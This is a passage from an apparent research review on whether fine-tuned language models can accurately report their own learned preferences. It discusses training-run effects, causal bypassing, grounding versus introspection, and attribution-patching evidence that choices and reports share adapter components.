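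Failing to find a difference between two scores is not evidence that they are equal. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* therefore calculates the smallest upper limit that the data can support for the difference. For the two GPT models, assuming independent errors, this limit is .04 plus 1.645 standard errors of the difference, or about .14. The published results support only the claim that the models' report accuracies differ by less than that.

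### Choosing the analysis before seeing the results

An analyst who already has the data can choose among three measures (Pearson, Spearman and cosine), two ways of combining agents, two answer keys, four ceilings (1, the noise ceiling, decision fit and the level after report training) and three baselines (0, the naive model and another model). That makes 144 possible scores for the same choices and reports. Many would be similar, but an analyst who wanted GPT-4o-mini to score higher could choose the naive baseline with a ceiling of 1, one who wanted GPT-4o to score higher could choose decision fit as the ceiling, and both could give a sensible reason.

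Choosing which model to report has a similar effect. Suppose 15 training runs are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of .04. The run with the highest score will then score about .07 above its true level on average. Atkinson and colleagues chose the settings behind Qwen3-32B's .83 partly for report accuracy. That suited their aim of studying the internals of an accurate reporter, but the score doesn't estimate how a typical run would perform. Scoring the chosen run on agents not used in the selection would remove the inflation from lucky measurements of particular agents.

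Blandfort and Pawar show how to limit this freedom. They tuned their methods on one part of the data and wrote down their claims, numerical limits and fallback wording before scoring any predictions on the rest. Of 13 claims, nine held, one held partly and three failed. One failed claim concerned a method that predicted a model's behaviour by watching it act in invented scenarios. Showing the exact test questions to the model that wrote the scenarios raised the correlation by .22 in the development data but lowered it by .01 in the final data.

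The researchers also decided beforehand what they would conclude from each position the interval might take relative to a margin of .05. That margin was a fifth of the average correlation that their strongest method of asking had reached in the development data. For the advantage of asking about the model itself instead of AI agents in general, the upper end of the interval was below .05, so they could conclude that any advantage was smaller than the margin. For the difference between frontier and smaller models, the interval reached .17, so they could say only that they had detected no improvement. They later added an analysis of how flattering the models' answers were, and labelled it descriptive because they had already seen the results.

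A similar plan for a preference experiment would name one main measure, answer key, ceiling and baseline for each claim, and set the rules for discarding answers and choosing training runs. A choice made in advance can still be a poor one, and decision fit would still be an easier ceiling for a model that learned badly. Researchers should therefore also publish the full grid of scores, including the raw r, b and c, so that readers who prefer another ceiling can do the division themselves.

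Anyone could now fill in much of this grid for the two GPT models from the public data. An analyst can no longer settle the choices for those data without knowing the main results, but could settle them now and apply them to a new training run with newly drawn weights.

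## When accurate reports appear, and whether they share a cause with the choices

A new training run could greatly change how accurately a model reports its preferences while barely changing its choices. Atkinson and colleagues found large differences in report accuracy between models that had learned their preferences about equally well, and even between two points in a single run.

### Choices first, reports later

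The team trained five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, to choose for the same 100 agents. These models process text in a series of *layers*, from 28 in the smallest to 64 in the largest. The team kept the original parameters fixed and trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters in every layer.

All five models reached a decision fit of about .9, but the accuracy of their reports differed. Before training, every model except the smallest described its own choices better than chance, and the larger ones were more accurate. This was probably because the same common sense shaped both their choices and their reports. That advantage disappeared as random weights replaced the models' ordinary preferences, and only the 32B model began to recover its original level. The 14B model did not learn to report its new preferences accurately, and the 4B and 8B models finished with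 negative scores.

The table below follows the tuned 32B run, which the team selected from 15 runs based on the average of decision fit and report accuracy after 2,000 updates. Each update used 32 choices.

| Updates | Choices seen per agent | Decision fit | Report accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 320 | .82 | .25 |
| 3,000 | about 960 | .92 | .83 |

Decision fit rose only slightly, so most of the gain came from better reports, although the training data contained only choices.

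Reports become accurate at different levels of decision fit and after different numbers of examples. GPT-4o, trained on only 50 different choices per agent, had a decision fit close to that of the 32B model after 1,000 updates, and its reports scored .54.

The delay is not universal either. Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 combinations of settings on two of Google's Gemma-4 models, E4B and 31B. In these runs, report accuracy either rose with decision fit or stayed low throughout. Some 31B runs reached a decision fit of at least .9 and a report accuracy of at least .8. All the other runs with a high decision fit had a report accuracy of .3 or less. An average over such runs would not describe any of them, so researchers should publish each run's score.

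Report accuracy can also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. The team had trained and tested the Qwen3 models in a mode where they answer immediately. It then tested 19 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from the 32B run with reasoning switched on, so that the model could write out intermediate steps before giving its weights. With reasoning, report accuracy stayed comparatively high throughout training and ended close to the score without reasoning. This was a single run with no estimate of uncertainty, but it suggests that the model already had usable information about its preferences when its immediate reports scored only .25.

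Reasoning also lets the model infer its weights from its own choices, which the separate contexts had prevented. It could imagine several pairs of hotels, choose between them in writing, and base its report on those choices. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic excludes such cases from introspection by requiring that the internal state influence the report without passing through the model's written output. Researchers who score reports in reasoning mode should therefore check the written reasoning for simulated choices.

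*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) also finds a gap between having information and reporting it, in a different task. The researchers gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered the model's internal activity at one of them, and asked it which one. Early in the model's original training, a simple classifier could identify the sentence from the internal activity 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). In the finished base model, the classifier was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. The finished model's accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers made the alteration at layer 6 instead of layer 0, so even a fully trained model's low score may reflect the test settings.

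To judge a training method, researchers therefore need to score several model sizes and settings over the course of training. If they had tested Qwen3-32B only after 1,000 updates, they would have concluded that learning from choices hardly improves reports. If they had tested only the 8B model, they would have concluded that it makes reports misleading.

### When a correct report bypasses the preference

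Fine-tuning might teach a model that Prometheus likes noise and, separately, make it choose noisy hotels for him. In that case, removing the preference from its choices would not stop the model from reporting that he likes noise.

*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, by Morris and Plunkett, defines *causal bypassing* as a case where an intervention, here fine-tuning, produces both an internal state and an accurate report of it, but the report does not depend on the state. Morris and Plunkett compare this to a person who has read that people generally judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The person may correctly guess that they are doing this now, without having noticed themselves doing it. A report is *grounded* if it depends on the state it describes.

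Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning in their own experiment may have given the models a disposition to report the right weights without introspection.

The difference matters most in unfamiliar situations. Training cannot give a model facts about its behaviour in every context, so reports based on stored facts may be wrong in contexts nobody has tested. Later training might also change how the model chooses hotels without updating its stored description of those choices. A grounded report would be more likely to change with the behaviour.

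To rule out bypassing, Morris and Plunkett look for an intervention that changes an internal state and could plausibly produce an accurate report only through that state. Their best example was Lindsey's experiment with Claude. He added a pattern representing a concept, such as text in capitals, to the model's internal activity and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Capital letters are unrelated to the idea of an injected thought, so the pattern seemed unlikely to make the model say yes unless the model had detected the change.

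A reader's comment on *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* suggested another reason a model might report detecting an injected concept. The injection might incline the model to talk about the concept, and saying yes would give it the opportunity. Lindsey then changed the prompt so that a model answering no could also talk about a concept of its choice, and the results were similar. This makes the alternative explanation less likely, though the commenter still wanted more experiments.

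Fine-tuning is a much less targeted intervention than adding one pattern, since it can change a model's choices and its self-description together. Sometimes a single change inside the model may produce both effects. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied Gemma 3 12B models trained to make consistently risky or consistently safe choices. The trained adapter added almost the same pattern to the model's activity for any text, even text about the Battle of Trafalgar. Training a single fixed pattern directly also led the model to make the intended choices and describe itself correctly. Bozoukov and colleagues extended this analysis to two other behaviours, including writing insecure code.

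One fixed pattern is unlikely to explain 500 different weights, because the model has to prefer noise for one agent and quiet for another. But when Wang and colleagues studied facts about codenames, such as which city "City 12345" stood for, they added the learned pattern only where the codename appeared. A preference-trained model might similarly retrieve a different pattern for each agent's name and use it for both choices and reports.

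The next table compares this possibility with two others. For each, it gives the expected results of two interventions, assuming researchers could make them cleanly.

| Source of the report | Remove the preference behind the choices | Disrupt only the comparison of the two options |
|---|---|---|
| A separate fact about the agent | Report stays the same | Report stays the same |
| A stored preference that the choices also use | Report changes | Report stays the same |
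| The process of choosing | Report changes | Report changes |

### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that even a grounded report would not be enough. Besides privileged access, they require *second-order computation*, which means the model must have a representation about another of its representations, such as "my answer was a guess".

Every layer of a network works on the activity of earlier layers, so a model can use its internal states without performing second-order computation. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its own internal states, but this is not usually called introspection. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activity exceeds a certain size. The rule's reports could be reliable and causally connected to the alteration without any self-monitoring.

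They judge that Plunkett and colleagues' design controls well for privileged access but doesn't settle whether the model uses second-order computation, because it may simply retrieve a stored fact about its preferences. They add that the preference weights are stable traits rather than features of a particular computation. The report prompt asks about a specific pair of hotels, but the correct answer is the same for any pair, so a model could answer correctly without considering the hotels.

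Singh and colleagues' own experiments show how an accurate report can be misleading. They repeated Lindsey's test on open models and added trials in which they left the model's internal activity unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected real injections better than chance, but they also often reported injections on the prompt-only trials. Even when the researchers offered prompt manipulation as a third answer, the models could not reliably distinguish it from injection, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

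Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* that detecting an unusual internal state can itself be introspective. They require the report to be grounded and internal, and not a direct translation of the change into an answer. The researchers altered three models' internal states at one of ten positions in a text, or at none, and asked each model which position, if any, had been altered. The models named the right position in 44% to 66% of altered trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Random changes of the same size did not produce this result, so a simple size threshold like the one Singh and colleagues imagine would not explain it.

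Zou and colleagues also traced the model's answer to two small groups of components. One group influenced whether the model reported a change, and the other helped select the position. Resetting the first group to its normal activity suppressed the reports, even when the second group still supplied the position. This is evidence about how the report arises, which accuracy alone cannot provide. Whether this process amounts to second-order computation depends partly on how much a representation must do to count as being about another one.

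### Where the preference enters the network

Atkinson and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether choices and reports depend on the same learned information. They first located that information in the 32B model after 1,000 updates, when its report accuracy was .25, and after 3,000, when it was .83.

They removed the adapter from the first layer, then the first two, and so on, and did the same backwards from the last layer. After each removal, they correlated both the model's learned weights and its reported weights with the target weights. The point where a correlation had made half its total change shows roughly which layers it relied on. In the accurate model, these halfway points came five or six layers earlier than in the inaccurate one. An accurate Gemma-4 31B model also relied on relatively early layers.

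The team's explanation is that the original model already has machinery for putting information into words, and that this machinery cannot use a preference that enters the network too late, even though the preference can still influence the choice of A or B. The removals are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, because the preference might have moved earlier for reasons unrelated to reporting.

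The team therefore controlled which layers of a model could learn. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers and reports poorly when all of them have adapters. When the researchers trained adapters only in the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the reports became much more accurate, and decision fit was still at least .75. They also did the reverse, training only the later layers. Report accuracy was negative when they left out the first 5, 10 or 15 layers, and about zero when they left out 20 or more. The improvement therefore came from learning in the early layers, not from having fewer parameters to train.

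This is stronger evidence that location matters, because the researchers chose the location. It also suggests why smaller models fail. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that the 4B and 8B models learn only the late kind of preference information, while the 14B model learns both. That could explain why the smaller models lack self-knowledge, but not why their reports tend to point in the wrong direction, which remains unexplained.

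### Do choices and reports use the same parts?

Early storage would help reports even if the model had stored separate facts for choosing and reporting. To test whether choosing and reporting share parts, the team started from two versions of the 32B model, one after 1,000 updates and one after 3,000. On each version, they trained a second, smaller adapter on choices for one new agent, using the same data, settings and initial values. They collected 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the 3,000-update version reported accurately.

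The researchers then used *attribution patching* to estimate how much each component of the small adapter mattered for each task. They increased the adapter's strength in seven steps, from nearly off to nearly full, and measured how sensitive the model's predictions were to each component at each step. The predictions were the letter A or B for choice prompts, and the signs and digits of the five weights for report prompts. They averaged the results over 50 prompts of each kind.

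This gave two lists of importance scores for each model, one for choosing and one for reporting. The team calls the cosine similarity between the lists *attribution similarity*. It is close to 1 if the same components matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and close to 0 if the lists are unrelated.

| | Accurate models | Inaccurate models |
|---|---|---|
| Average attribution similarity | .34 | .08 |
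| Standard deviation | .26 | .10 |
| Most important layer for choices | 38 | 49 |
| Most important layer for reports | 38 | 38 |

The difference of .26 has a 95% interval of .16 to .36. When the team compared ten pairs chosen at random, without its selection rules, the difference was .21 (.09 to .33). The layer results also fit the earlier ones, since reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups, but in the inaccurate models the information behind the choices had its main effect 11 layers later.

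Importance scores only estimate what would happen if a component were missing, so the team checked them by intervening. It ranked the parameter matrices in each small adapter by their importance for one task, switched on only the top k, and tested the model on the other task. It measured the result as

share recovered = 1 − Dₖ / D₀,

where Dₖ is the distance between the predictions of the complete model and those of the model with k matrices switched on, and D₀ is the same distance with none switched on. (The distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.) A share of 1 means that the selected matrices reproduce the full effect of the adapter.

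Accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than inaccurate ones to recover the same share. So the matrices that mattered most for choosing also worked well for reporting, and vice versa. This is evidence against the idea that accurate models generally store the information for choosing and reporting completely separately. Randomly selected matrices also recovered more in the accurate models than in the inaccurate ones, which may mean that the two tasks share information across much of the adapter.

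### How far the shared parts take the argument

Attribution similarity is better at distinguishing accurate models from inaccurate ones as groups than at classifying individual models. If the scores in each group followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen accurate model would score higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 82% of the time. Roughly one accurate model in six would score below the average for inaccurate models. Such a model might have learned its preferences and a correct description of them separately, as the causal bypassing account predicts, or the measure might not capture what the two tasks share.

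Another weakness is that the accurate models in the main comparison all came from the later starting point and the inaccurate ones all came from the earlier, so the difference could reflect some other effect of longer training. A test within one model avoids this problem. For the 32B model after 1,000 updates, Atkinson and colleagues calculated attribution similarity and report accuracy for each of the 100 agents and found a correlation of .20, with an interval of .01 to .38. By itself, this is weak support for the idea that shared parts make reports accurate. The Gemma-4 31B runs would allow another test, because the accurate and inaccurate models there come from separate runs rather than successive stages of one run.

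All these experiments used adapters, mostly on one family of models, and linear preferences over five attributes. Researchers outside OpenAI cannot repeat them on GPT-4o because its parameters are not public. It is therefore unknown whether GPT-4o's reports, which began this line of research, depend on the same parts of the model as its choices.

Even a clear result would support grounding more than introspection in Singh and colleagues' sense. Singh and colleagues ask for evidence of a second-order process that researchers can separate from the ordinary one, whereas Atkinson and colleagues look for overlap between choosing and reporting. That overlap could appear because the model uses the same stored preference for both tasks, without representing its own processing. To tell whether the model is reporting a stored preference or how it chose, researchers would have to disrupt the comparison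 of options while leaving the stored preference intact.

Rubin and colleagues describe work by Zilu Tang, Atkinson and others, published in October 2026, which found that accurate reports of an internal signal can rely on correlated information instead of the signal itself. Training on examples with interventions reduced that reliance. Researchers could also strengthen the case for grounding with a more specific intervention, by trying to reverse only the internal representation of Prometheus's taste for noise. If his report is grounded, the model should start choosing quieter hotels for him and report a negative weight on noise, while its other four reported weights stay the same.
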